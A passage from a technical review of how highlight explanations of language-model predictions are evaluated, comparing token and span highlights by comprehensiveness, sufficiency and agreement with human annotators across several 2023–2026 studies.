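where "shared" is the number of tokens or phrases that both methods highlight, and "total" is the number that at least one of them highlights. It runs from 0.5 for no overlap to 1 for identical highlights.

| | Tokens | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between methods | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| The same figures as shared / total | 0.22 | 0.38 |
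| Random agreement, with four tokens per text | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Random agreement, with each method's own highlight sizes | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Kamp and colleagues compare the averages with the chance baseline in the third row, and agreement exceeds it by 0.07 for tokens and 0.12 for phrases. But that baseline assumes four highlighted tokens, and the rule often highlights more. The last row averages their later baselines, which shuffle each method's scores and apply the same rule. Agreement exceeds these by about 0.03 for both tokens and phrases. Methods agree more on phrases mostly because chance agreement is higher for them.

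Because of this weakness, the researchers revised the rule to average only the positive scores. The number of highlighted tokens then fell to between 3.3 and 4.6, close to the annotators' average, and each method agreed with every other method at least as much as with its own shuffled scores.

Agreement between methods and people stayed about the same when the researchers counted phrases instead of tokens. Agreement should have risen if the methods had mostly chosen the wrong word within the right phrase. Extending each highlighted token to its full phrase may therefore do little for plausibility unless people would also choose that phrase.

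The study doesn't measure comprehensiveness. The researchers cautiously suggest treating agreement between methods as a sign of faithfulness, reasoning that a result is more credible when different approaches reproduce it. But similar methods can share the same errors, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that many methods disagree simply because they calculate different quantities.

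### Better methods and changes of form

These results are compatible with a trade-off between tokens and spans. Improving a poor token method can raise both scores, but switching from a good token method to spans can raise one score and lower the other. The example of the sleeping and running man, where each highlight is limited to four tokens, illustrates this.

| Highlight | Comprehensiveness | Token F1 |
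|---|---|---|
| Weak token method: running, bench, on, in | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Good token method: sleeping, running, bench, park | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Spans: "is sleeping", "is running" | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The good token method scores roughly twice as high as the weak one on both comprehensiveness and F1, so a study that compared only token methods would show no trade-off between the two scores. Spans have a higher F1 than the good token method but lower comprehensiveness, so comparing those two would show a trade-off. Comparing spans with the weak token method would show none, because spans score higher on both.

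Results from Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the trade-off between plausibility and comprehensiveness can be small in practice. Removing the words that annotators highlighted changed predictions about as often as removing the same number of words chosen by the best attribution methods in the study. A method that selected the highlighted words would agree perfectly with the annotators and be about as comprehensive as those methods.

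## Experiments with large language models

Researchers can get a highlight from a large language model either by computing it from the model's behaviour, by deleting words or tracing gradients and attention, or by asking the model to copy out the parts of the input that support its answer. The second method produces more generated text, so only the first gives a measurement, whether or not it is accurate.

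Results for one kind therefore may not hold for the other. Models learn from human writing what a good reason looks like, so they may quote convincing phrases even when something else determined the prediction. Named spans also usually come without scores, so researchers can't trim them to a fixed number of tokens. In the example of the sleeping and running man, a model might quote "sleeping on a bench" and "running in the park". This highlight has a comprehensiveness of 0.75, slightly more than the 0.73 of the best four tokens, but it uses eight tokens.

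### Changing the language of the explanation

Banerjee and colleagues studied named spans in two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. They prompted the models for a label, one to three short spans copied exactly from the input, and a brief prose explanation. They used e-SNLI, FEVER and HateXplain in English and in machine translations into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. For each translated input, they asked for the prose explanation once in the input's language and once in English. The quoted spans stayed in the input's language both times, so the researchers could mask them in the same text and compare the effects. Both versions highlight spans, so a difference between tokens and spans can't explain any conflict between comprehensiveness and agreement here.

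On e-SNLI with Qwen, asking for English lowered comprehensiveness for Hindi from 0.719 to 0.461 and raised agreement with human highlights from 0.417 to 0.467. For Bengali, comprehensiveness fell from 0.488 to 0.419, and agreement rose more than for Hindi, from 0.375 to 0.507. Comprehensiveness fell most for Hindi on FEVER, also with Qwen, from 0.579 to 0.101.

The next table averages the changes over the four languages and two models. Comprehensiveness here counts changed labels and sufficiency counts preserved ones, so higher is better for both.

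| Effect of asking for English | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement | Cases in which agreement rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | −0.11 | +0.08 | +0.08 | 6 of 8 |
| FEVER | −0.24 | +0.15 | +0.01 | 6 of 8 |
| HateXplain | −0.08 | +0.06 | −0.02 | 4 of 8 |

Comprehensiveness fell in all 24 cases, and the fall was statistically significant in 19. The results for agreement were mixed. For Chinese, agreement fell in both models on FEVER, but on e-SNLI it fell with Qwen and rose with Llama, from 0.129 to 0.379.

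On hate speech, English explanations tended to lower both scores. Both fell in about 51% of Qwen's examples, compared with 22% on e-SNLI. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that slurs, slang and cultural references are lost when a model explains its label in English. For one Chinese post, Llama's Chinese explanation quoted a slur, and masking the slur changed the label from hate speech to merely offensive. Its English explanation left out the slur and quoted a demand that the targeted group leave the city, and masking that quotation did not change the label.

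Larger losses of comprehensiveness did not generally come with larger gains in agreement, although the researchers call the overall pattern a trade-off. Over the 24 cases, the correlation between the two changes is only 0.04. FEVER had by far the largest loss of comprehensiveness and almost no gain in agreement.

Several checks support the finding that the language of the explanation affects comprehensiveness. Accuracy never differed by more than 0.01 between the two versions, so the models seem to have understood the inputs equally well. Across five rewordings of the e-SNLI prompt, comprehensiveness scores had a standard deviation of about 0.03, far less than the Hindi gap of 0.258 for Qwen. The evidence is weaker for the smaller gaps, such as Llama's gap of 0.044 on Bengali, which is not much more than the variation from wording alone.

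The instruction to write the explanation in English can affect which spans the model quotes, even when the spans come first, because the model reads the instruction before it writes anything. When the researchers asked for the explanation first and the spans afterwards, comprehensiveness changed by no more than 0.008. The two orders also produced mostly the same spans, with an average overlap of 0.78 according to the paper's main text and 0.87 according to its appendix.

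These checks don't establish why comprehensiveness fell. Banerjee and colleagues note that sufficiency rose in all 24 cases, and they infer that the English instruction leads models to quote spans that work well as a summary but that the prediction doesn't need. A difference in length is an unlikely explanation, since quoting fewer words would normally lower both scores. But both changes would also occur if the English instruction made labels less sensitive to any masking. The full results give some reason to suspect this, because in 53 of the 54 combinations of task, model and language, predictions stayed the same more often without the quoted spans than with only those spans. Masking random spans of the same length would show how much of the change depends on the words the models chose, but the study has no such baseline.

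The agreement scores on e-SNLI also differ from those in other studies. Banerjee and colleagues took the annotators' prose explanations and looked for words that also appeared in the input, rather than using the words that annotators marked. They matched 72% of the explanations' words in English but only 47% in Arabic, because translation makes exact matches rarer. The same reference applies whichever language the model uses for its explanation, so the comparison between the two is still fair, but the absolute scores mean little.

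### Testing highlights against a known source

Masking tests are indirect because researchers don't know what the model relied on. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* avoids this problem by constructing inputs for which the right explanation is known. In one example, a model first answers from memory that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Newport. It is then given a false passage that places the headquarters in Ankara. If the model now answers "Ankara", it used the passage, and if it still answers "Newport", it used its memory. With two false passages that name different cities, the answer shows which passage the model used. Other versions add an irrelevant passage, such as one about a wrestling company in Santiago.

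The researchers tested token attributions for five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Three of the methods are standard: integrated gradients, attention weights from one head in the last layer, and feature ablation, which masks one token at a time. The fourth, MechLight, is their own. It looks for the attention head that did most to favour the model's answer over a rival answer. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and each head adds to or subtracts from these logits. If a is the answer the model gave and b is the rival, then

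head score = (head's contribution to the logit of a) − (head's contribution to the logit of b)

A head that adds 2.0 to "Ankara" and 0.5 to "Newport" scores 1.5, whereas a head that adds 3.0 to both scores zero because it doesn't change the difference between them. MechLight selects the highest-scoring head across all layers. Each input token's importance is then the attention weight this head gives it when the model produces the answer.

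One test measured how well the top five importance scores in the passage predict whether the model used the passage or its memory. Another measured the reciprocal of the answer word's rank (1 for first place, 0.5 for second) when the model had copied the answer from the passage. The table gives typical results with one conflicting passage.

| | Uncertainty about the source removed | Reciprocal rank of the answer word |
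|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 19.8% | 0.175 |
| MechLight | 16.5% | 0.345 |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | 0.310 |
| Attention weights | about 9% | 0.147 |

Integrated gradients often ranked the answer word among the top few tokens, but their scores looked much the same whether or not the model had used the passage. A reader who saw "Ankara" highlighted would probably find the explanation sensible but learn little about where the answer came from. With two passages, MechLight was the best method overall, but it removed only 24.9% of the uncertainty about which one the model had used, compared with 17.9% for feature ablation. MechLight has an advantage in this test because it uses the rival answer, which the other methods don't need and which may not exist in ordinary use.

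Position affected all the methods. Given two long passages, feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, while attention weights and MechLight tended to favour the earlier one. These biases remained when the researchers swapped the passages, so the passages' content doesn't cause them. The researchers can't say whether the models or the methods are responsible.

Accuracy also dropped as the input grew. Single passages average about 40 tokens in two of the datasets and 600 to 700 in the other two. On ConflictQA, which has long passages, every method often failed to rank the answer word in the top ten. The researchers inspected 50 failures from each dataset. In roughly half of those from ConflictQA, the highlight fell on names or descriptions close to the answer, so extending it to the surrounding phrase might have captured the answer. In about a third of the failures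 on short passages, the highlight fell on punctuation or generic words, and extending it would be less likely to help.

The researchers also ran deletion tests on two models and two datasets, and the results conflict with the known-source tests. MechLight was best overall at identifying the source, but it ranked third or fourth out of four on comprehensiveness in all eight comparisons. Attention weights had the highest comprehensiveness for Qwen2.5-7B with one conflicting passage, although they revealed little about the source. The printed scores run into the hundreds, far larger than expected for changes in an answer's log probability, so only their order is informative. The sufficiency results agree better with the known-source tests, since MechLight ranked first in four of the eight comparisons.

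This may be partly because many different deletions can change an answer. Several highlights in the inspected failures fell on the question instead of the passage. Removing "What is the capital of" would probably change the answer, but those words don't show which passage the model used. So a highlight can be comprehensive without showing what a user wants to know.

### Removing sentences from a prompt

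Many commercial models can only be studied through their prompts and responses. For these "black-box" models, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) proposes ESCI, which highlights whole sentences of the prompt. A small network is trained on a model's responses to many prompts to score how well a prompt and a response fit together. A second network then learns to select a few prompt sentences that fit a chosen sentence of the response well, while the remaining prompt sentences fit it poorly. After training, ESCI needs no further queries to the model.

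To test a highlight, the researchers delete the selected sentences, have the model write a new response, and measure how far that response still supports the original sentence. They call this remaining support comprehensiveness, so lower scores are better, the opposite of ERASER's convention. Their sufficiency score measures the support that remains when the prompt contains only the selected sentences, so higher scores are better. The table shows results for WikiBio, in which models write short biographies from lists of facts.

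| | Llama 3.1 8B: selected sentences removed (lower is better) | Llama 3.1 8B: only selected sentences kept (higher is better) | Gemma 2 9B: selected sentences removed | Gemma 2 9B: only selected sentences kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.512 | 0.620 | 0.572 | 0.800 |
| The model's own choice when asked | 0.457 | 0.523 | 0.425 | 0.714 |
| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.529 | 0.659 | 0.589 | 0.839 |
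| Random sentences | 0.652 | 0.408 | 0.814 | 0.531 |

For both models, removing the sentences that the model named did more damage than removing those that ESCI computed, but the named sentences were less sufficient. Rezaee and colleagues subtract the removal score from the sufficiency score and report that ESCI outperforms the models' own choices, but in their figures Gemma's own choices score higher than ESCI (0.289 versus 0.228). When they measured survival by semantic similarity or by the probability of the original sentence, ESCI did better for both models. Because the result depends on how survival is measured, this evidence doesn't support a general rule that named highlights are less comprehensive than computed ones.

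The adapted version of LIME had a better combined score than ESCI for both models on all three measures. However, ESCI requires fewer queries when there are many prompts to explain. LIME needed about 1,000 queries for each prompt, whereas ESCI needed 20,000 for training and none afterwards.

Deletion is less reliable when the model can reproduce the missing content from its training. Suppose a prompt includes a sentence saying that a famous physicist was born in Ulm. If the researchers delete that sentence, the model may still write "born in Ulm" because it learned the fact in training. The sentence then looks unimportant, even if the model used it the first time. The false passages about Newport County avoid this problem, since a model couldn't have learned in training that the club has its headquarters in Ankara.

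The scores in the table come from a separate model that judges whether the new response entails or contradicts the original sentence. The researchers discard this model's "neutral" verdict, so a response that only omits a fact can score about 0.5. The scores therefore don't measure the share of the content that survived, and the differences from random sentences are more informative than the scores themselves.

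Rezaee and colleagues also report "plausibility", but they measure it by agreement with other models and explanation methods, not with people. In a test on responses by GPT-4o Mini, ESCI's top sentence was among the top choices of five language models 64% to 75% of the time. This is weak evidence about what human readers would find plausible. The deletion results cover only Llama and Gemma, which are far less capable than the leading models of late 2026.

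### A legal expert's view of computed spans

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), a person did judge the highlights. The model being explained, LEGAL-BERT, is much smaller than the others in this section. It reads cases from the European Court of Human Rights and predicts whether the court found a violation, with an F1 of 0.77.

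The researchers compared two ways of computing spans, MaRC and ISR. MaRC searches for a mask that keeps the text needed for the prediction, leaves out little useful text, and is as short as possible. ISR tries several token attribution methods on each case and chooses the set of spans that changes the model's output most when masked. The researchers required ISR to highlight runs of at least five tokens because they doubted that a single token could be a meaningful legal reason.

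MaRC's normalised comprehensiveness was 0.78 and ISR's was 0.62, compared with 0.46 for LIME and 0.45 for random scores. MaRC and ISR have an advantage in this test because they search directly for highlights that affect the model's output. The methods also produced highlights of different lengths. When the researchers removed equal shares of the text and retrained the model, plain attention weights did best.

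Neither method convinced the legal expert. The expert saw only the highlighted text from ten cases and judged whether it supported a violation and whether it was enough to establish one. ISR's highlights did neither in nine cases, and MaRC's did neither in seven. Many highlights were fragments, such as "stated that, based", or the end of one numbered paragraph joined to the start of the next. Others stopped just before a critical term.

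Ten cases and one judge are too few for precise conclusions, but they are enough to show that such fragments are unreadable. The study shows that adjacent tokens don't necessarily form a sensible span. The methods had enough space to select readable passages. Another expert, who knew that the court had found a violation, marked whole paragraphs or long continuous passages totalling 3,959 tokens, fewer than the 5,183 that MaRC selected.

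The expert's verdict mixes two problems. Some highlights may have marked relevant facts but cut them off, and extending those to complete clauses would help. Others may have appeared because the model relied on legally irrelevant cues, and extending them would only make that easier to see. Namazov and colleagues emphasise the lack of genuine legal grounds, but their examples show cut-off highlights more clearly than wrong grounds.

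They also tested whether language models could replace the expert. The best of the three models, Llama 3.1 70B, had a Cohen's kappa of 0.40 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) with the expert on whether the highlights were sufficient. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71, so the true agreement could be negligible, good, or anything in between. Newer models may do better, but this result is another reason not to treat agreement among models as evidence of what people find plausible.

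### Sentences, tokens and both together

Explanations made of complete sentences avoid broken fragments. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared explanations based on sentences, single tokens, and a combination of the two. They explained the answers that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave to questions about Wikipedia passages. They identified the most important sentences and tokens with a method that alters the passage and measures the effect on the answer. A fixed template then turned these into a statement of what the model had relied on.

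To measure simulatability, the study gave a second model, GPT-5-mini, the passage, the first model's answer to one question, and a new question about the same passage. GPT-5-mini then predicted the first model's answer to the new question, with and without the explanation. The table shows how much each explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions over 1,204 pairs of questions, averaged over the three models.

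| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Most important token | −0.3 |
| Most important sentence | 13.8 |
| Most important sentence and tokens | 8.6 |
| The model's own explanation, written after its answer | 3.5 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning, written before its answer | 21.5 |

Sentences helped far more than tokens, but the comparison doesn't use equal token budgets, and a whole sentence conveys much more than one word. Three tokens helped only slightly more than one. More surprisingly, adding tokens to the sentences reduced the gain by more than a third, even though the combination contains the same kind of sentence evidence. GPT-5-mini may have treated the listed words as a sign that the rest of the sentence didn't matter. A method that combines tokens and spans may therefore lose some of the spans' benefit if it presents both at once, at least when the explanation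 is given to another language model.

The large gain from step-by-step reasoning comes partly from the information it gives about the passage. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, accuracy still rose by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 points for Llama's own answers, so much of the benefit was not specific to Llama. A highlighted sentence could also help by drawing attention to a useful part of the passage, whether or not the model relied on it.

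## Whether the two scores measure what they claim to

Most of the evidence so far depends on two indirect measures. Researchers mask text to find out what a model relied on, and they compare highlights with annotators' marks to find out what people consider sensible. Either measure can be wrong, and if its errors differ between tokens and spans, they can create a false trade-off or hide a real one.

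### Why masked text is a problem

A drop in probability after masking should reflect lost evidence. If "sleeping" and "running" are masked, a model should give contradiction a lower probability because the conflicting words are gone. But a classifier fine-tuned on complete sentences may not have learned to handle missing words, so its prediction may change simply because the input is unusual. Kamp and colleagues note that masking or removing words often leaves incomplete, ungrammatical sentences that cause irregular behaviour. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, meaning that they are unlike the model's training data.

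In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) distinguish this problem, which arises when masked text is strange to the model, from the complaint that such text looks like nonsense to people, which they consider irrelevant to faithfulness. Sufficiency is more vulnerable to this problem than comprehensiveness because it usually involves more masking. In the 14-word example about the sleeping and running man, a budget of four means masking four words to test comprehensiveness and ten to test sufficiency.

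It is less clear whether masking affects the scores of scattered tokens and whole spans equally. Sun masked the same total number of tokens for each type of explanation, but the gaps are arranged differently. Masking "sleeping", "running", "bench" and "park" leaves four gaps and breaks up four phrases. Masking "is sleeping" and "is running" leaves two gaps and keeps "a man", "on a bench" and "in the park" whole. If broken phrases disrupt a model's predictions, the scattered tokens will seem more comprehensive than they are. But BERT learned to fill in masked words before its fine-tuning, and a single missing word may be easier to guess than a missing phrase, which would make the scattered tokens seem less comprehensive than they are.

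The sufficiency test probably favours spans, because a whole phrase is closer to ordinary text than scattered words are. Unnatural text should cause the fewest problems for explanations made of complete sentences, since deleting a sentence from a long passage usually leaves grammatical text.

### A wrapper that exploits masked text

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed how much a model's scores can depend on its behaviour on altered text. Goodhart's law is the rule that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. The researchers put a wrapper around an ordinary BERT classifier, including a second model that learns to recognise whether an input is a complete text, only a highlight, or a text with its highlight removed. In the last two cases, the second model also guesses which label the classifier originally predicted.

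When the text is complete, the wrapper returns the classifier's usual answer. It gives the original label a probability of 1 when the input is only a highlight, and 0 when the highlight is missing. Suppose the classifier gives a review a 0.7 probability of being positive, which falls to 0.4 when the highlight is removed. The wrapper changes 0.4 to 0, which raises comprehensiveness from 0.3 to 0.7, the highest value possible for that review.

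The next table gives comprehensiveness before and after wrapping, for highlights containing the top 10% of tokens.

| Source of the highlights | Film reviews: before | Film reviews: after | BoolQ: before | BoolQ: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

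The predictions and highlights for complete texts stayed the same. Even so, random highlights of film reviews ended up scoring far higher than LIME's had before wrapping. The order of the three real methods also reversed. LIME began as the most comprehensive and attention weights as the least, but after wrapping attention weights came first and LIME last. By then the scores mostly reflected how well the second model recognised each kind of altered text. (The printed random results are identical for both datasets, including those for sufficiency, so one set may be a copying error. The other rows show the same pattern.)

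Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on average on the film reviews because the original classifier was already 85.8% confident on average when it saw only the highlight. Comprehensiveness had plenty of room to rise because the classifier was still 77.7% confident without the highlight.

The experiment shows that two models can agree on every normal input and still get very different scores, which is a serious problem for comparisons between models. It doesn't show that ordinary scores are this far off, because nobody would build such a wrapper by accident. The problem matters less when comparing two explanations of one ordinary model, which contains nothing designed to recognise a particular method's highlights. Such a model could still react more strongly to some arrangements of gaps than to others. Hsia and colleagues tested only highlights made of individual tokens, so their results don't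 show whether spans would be harder to exploit.

### Normalising for the model

Comparisons between models have another weakness, unrelated to strange text. Edin and colleagues study the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop in a model's output as tokens are removed one at a time, starting with the highest-scored. Suppose one model adds up the effects of four words, worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Removing them in that order lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an average of 0.75. In a second model, the words are worth 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the average is 0.90. Both rankings are perfect, but the second gets a better score because its model relies on fewer words.

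The best possible score also depends on how a model combines words. The researchers compared two models that each use two pairs of words, one pair worth 0.7 and the other 0.3. The best possible score is 0.60 if either word in a pair is enough, as with "great" and "superb", and 0.925 if the model needs both, as with "sleeping" and "running".

Their solution is to place each score between the worst and best possible scores for the same model and input:

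normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The paper's printed formula subtracts the highest score in the numerator, but its algorithm subtracts the lowest, which must be what the researchers intended. Finding the exact lowest and highest scores means trying every order in which the words can be removed, and a 12-word text has 479 million. A faster version keeps only the most promising partial orders, usually five at a time. It takes about a minute for 100 tokens on a data-centre chip and ten minutes for 512. For models trained on a set of news articles, it had to keep 1,000 partial orders instead of five, possibly because some words had an effect only when removed together.

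On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Across 12 models and eight attribution methods, normalising the scores often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but it rarely changed the order of the methods for a given model. The orders before and after normalising agreed least on SNLI, where the rank correlation for comprehensiveness was 0.81, so about one pair of methods in ten swapped places.

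Edin and colleagues suspect that counts of changed labels have the same weakness, because a model that relies on few words will change its label after fewer removals. The counts for BERT and BART in the benchmark of tokens and spans are therefore not directly comparable. Comparing explanation types within each model is safer.

Normalisation doesn't solve the problem of strange inputs, which Edin and colleagues treat as a separate criticism. Both limits come from masked text, so they may be distorted too. Normalisation would at least expose an extreme version of the wrapper, in which removing any word drove the probability to zero. Every order of removal would then get the same score, so the highest and lowest limits would be equal.

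### Masking tokens partially

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* introduced a gentler test in 2023 that removes part of every token instead of the whole of some tokens. The model represents each token as a list of numbers. The softened comprehensiveness test removes each number with a probability equal to the token's importance score, so a token with a score of 0.8 loses about 80% of its numbers and a token with a score of 0.1 loses about 10%. The sufficiency test keeps each number with that probability instead.

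The researchers checked how often each version gave a real attribution a better score than a random one. For comprehensiveness, the usual version did so 39.4% of the time and the softened version 52.9%. For sufficiency, the figures were 34.9% and 46.2%. Chance would give 50%. Ties may explain part of the shortfall, since negative drops count as zero in the usual scores, but even the softened scores are close to chance.

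One example is a medical abstract about the blood pressure drug aliskiren. An attribution method highlighted many repetitions of "aliskiren", "from" and "in", and its comprehensiveness was 0.813. A random highlight of the same length scored 0.853, perhaps because it covered a wider range of words. The softened scores seem better at separating the two, at 0.984 for the real method and 0.351 for the random one. But for a news story about a softball team, the usual scores were almost equal, at 0.186 and 0.194, while the softened ones were 0.997 and 0.003. The choice of words alone seems unlikely to have caused such a large gap. The softened test may have removed much more of the text for one method than for the other.

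*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that random scores can beat real attribution methods on a softened sufficiency test because they keep more words. With Llama 3.1 8B on film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while attention and the gradient-based methods kept between 17 and 21. Random scores reached a sufficiency of 0.132 (higher is better here), compared with 0.089 for the best of those methods. Only the paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, did better than random scores, at 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

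The researchers correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. For example, the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 average 0.60. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09, which lowers the average to 0.41 but preserves the order. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and combine the results.

With this correction, random scores came last on average sufficiency for both models tested, as they should. But on average comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the eight real methods for one model and two for the other, and most methods beat random scores only when the share was above about half.

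The results on BoolQ suggest that strange inputs are still a problem. Comprehensiveness in this test is the change in the model's output from masking part of the input, divided by the change from blanking out all of it, so a score of 1 means that both had the same effect. For one model, the real methods averaged between 1.56 and 2.40 on BoolQ, and random scores averaged 1.89. Masking part of the text at random therefore changed the output almost twice as much as removing all of it, which is hard to explain by lost evidence alone. These large values also dominate that model's overall average, so Grad-ELLM ranks first with BoolQ included but fourth without it.

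Huang and Chan acknowledge that their altered inputs may still differ from natural text. They also offer a version that freezes the attention weights at their values for the full text, so the output changes mainly because content is missing, not because attention shifts.

Softened scores don't seem to be just a more precise version of the usual ones. Muscato and colleagues computed both for about ten trained models on each of two hate speech datasets, one English and one Portuguese. The correlation between usual and softened comprehensiveness was 0.41 for English and 0.01 for Portuguese. Softened scores also work poorly for spans. All the words in a span share one score, so the test would remove as much of "is" as of "sleeping". The softened test also evaluates the full set of scores behind a highlight, while readers see only the highlight.

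### Training on masked inputs

The most direct remedy is to train the model on masked text. Hase and colleagues, whose search method found more comprehensive highlights than LIME, suggested adding randomly masked copies of the training examples to the training data. Other researchers remove the highest-scored words from the training data and retrain the model. Hsia and colleagues object that retraining produces a different model from the one that needed explaining.

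Another option, EVAL-X, leaves the original model alone and trains a separate evaluator on masked text, then has it predict the label from the highlight. The evaluator handles masked text well, but it can't tell whether a highlight contains evidence for the label or is just a code for it. Hsia and colleagues found that a highlighting system can get a perfect score by using such a code, for example by marking a full stop whenever the label is positive and a comma whenever it is negative.

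*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) avoids the objection to retraining by using masked inputs from the start. Its model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring masked words. During training, each token has the same chance of being masked, and that chance varies from 0 to 1, so the model sees texts ranging from complete to entirely masked.

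They set two conditions for a faithful explanation. The first, validity, is that the changes used to test the explanation are of a kind that the model encountered in training. The second, agreement (not to be confused with agreement with human highlights), is that the explanation predicts what those changes do:

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ tolerance

Training on masked text satisfies the validity condition but not necessarily the second condition. Steerling's input attribution masks one token at a time. In the review containing both "great" and "superb", those two words each get a score of zero, which predicts that removing both will change nothing, but removing them lowers the probability by 0.40. Masked training makes it more credible that this drop measures lost evidence, but the scores still fail to predict it.

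Random masking during training may also prepare a model better for scattered masked tokens than for masked spans. When each token has the same independent chance of being masked, every set of four tokens is equally likely, but far more of these sets are scattered than contiguous. In a text of 20 tokens, about 97% of the possible sets of four include at least one masked token without a masked neighbour. Masking runs of tokens during training as well would reduce this imbalance.

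The loss in performance seems manageable. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times more computing power. But the approach only helps people who can choose how to train a model. Researchers who want to explain an existing classifier, such as the BERT and BART models in the benchmark, still have to interpret its outputs on unfamiliar text.

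### What overlap with annotators measures

The best direct evidence that overlap tracks plausibility comes from Banerjee and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.67 between overlap and human ratings. Three bilingual annotators per language rated 100 explanations in each condition from 1 to 5 for how convincingly they justified the predicted label. The annotators saw the input, the label and the model's prose explanation, but not the quoted spans that the overlap score measures. The ratings and the overlap score are related because the prose usually discusses the quoted words, but people who saw only the spans might have judged them differently.

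Wrong predictions may also have raised the correlation between overlap and ratings. A model that chooses the wrong label will tend to quote words that the human annotators, who knew the correct label, did not mark, and raters will probably find its justification weak. Such cases pair low overlap with low ratings, but they don't show which of two highlights people prefer for the same prediction, which we need to know to compare tokens and spans. All the models in the study quoted spans, so the correlation doesn't show that people find separate words less convincing than phrases.

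Banerjee and colleagues also compared overlap with BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning and so counts related words that don't match exactly. The two measures moved in the same direction in 42 of 48 comparisons. This agreement makes it unlikely that differences in word forms caused the main results. It doesn't validate the human reference, because both measures use it.

In one of their examples, an Arabic text says that Egypt is a country in North Africa and that its capital is Cairo. The model had to check the claim that Cairo is the capital of Egypt. It quoted only the words stating that the capital is Cairo, and masking them changed the prediction. The human highlight also included the sentence about North Africa, so the overlap was 0.33. Few readers would find the model's choice less sensible. For one model, the researchers estimate that highlights with low overlap but high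 comprehensiveness make up about 12% of cases on e-SNLI and 9% on HateXplain. Some of these highlights may be unconvincing, but those like the Cairo example look like evidence of a conflict between the two scores only because the human highlight was longer than necessary.

### When annotators disagree

A single reference highlight also hides differences between annotators. Muscato and colleagues studied HateXplain, which has three annotators per post, and HateBRXplain, a set of Portuguese comments with two annotators each. They compared "hard" highlights, which keep the words a majority marked, with "soft" ones, which score each word by how many annotators marked it. They also used the union, which contains every word anyone marked.

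One of their examples is a post attacking supporters of immigration. The three annotators marked six, eight and five words. One model highlighted six words and labelled the post hate speech, the label two annotators chose. Another highlighted nine words and labelled it offensive, the label the second annotator chose. The models' token F1 scores depend heavily on the choice of reference.

| Reference | Words marked | Model with six words | Model with nine words |
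|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (same as the first annotator) | 6 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Second annotator | 8 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Third annotator | 5 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Union | 9 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The six-word highlight scores higher when compared with the words most annotators highlighted, and the nine-word highlight scores higher when compared with the words any annotator highlighted (the union), but neither result is wrong. The second annotator, who chose a different label, would find the nine-word highlight closer to their own.

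The same thing can happen to a whole ranking. Muscato and colleagues trained versions of one hate speech model on each kind of human highlight and used the model's attention weights as the explanation. They measured plausibility with token F1 and with a soft measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. Their results for HateXplain follow.

| Highlights used in training | Token F1 | Area under the precision-recall curve |
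|---|---|---|
| Hard (majority) | 0.504 | 0.745 |
| Union | 0.534 | 0.239 |
| Soft | 0.552 | 0.435 |

Training on hard highlights gives the worst result on the first measure and the best on the second. We can't attribute this reversal to annotator disagreement alone, because the soft measure changes how both the model's scores and the annotators' marks are treated. On HateBRXplain, where annotators agreed more, the same version of a second model scored best on both measures. This suggests that the choice of measure matters less when annotators largely agree, although two datasets are too few to be sure.

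Asking people for ratings doesn't remove the disagreement. In a small study, five people rated the highlights for 40 HateXplain posts. For one post, four gave a plausibility score of 4 and one gave a 3. For another, which relied on an implicit insult to women, the scores were 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The participants also rated faithfulness, and four of the five gave the first post's highlights full marks. They couldn't check what had influenced the model, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human judgement to test faithfulness.

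### Errors that create or hide a trade-off

The example of the sleeping and running man shows how these errors would affect a comparison of tokens and spans. Each explanation again highlights four tokens. The first row gives the true comprehensiveness, and the next three show how different errors or choices would change it.

| | Tokens: sleeping, running, bench, park | Spans: "is sleeping", "is running" |
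|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, no error | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Each separate gap lowers the probability by a further 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
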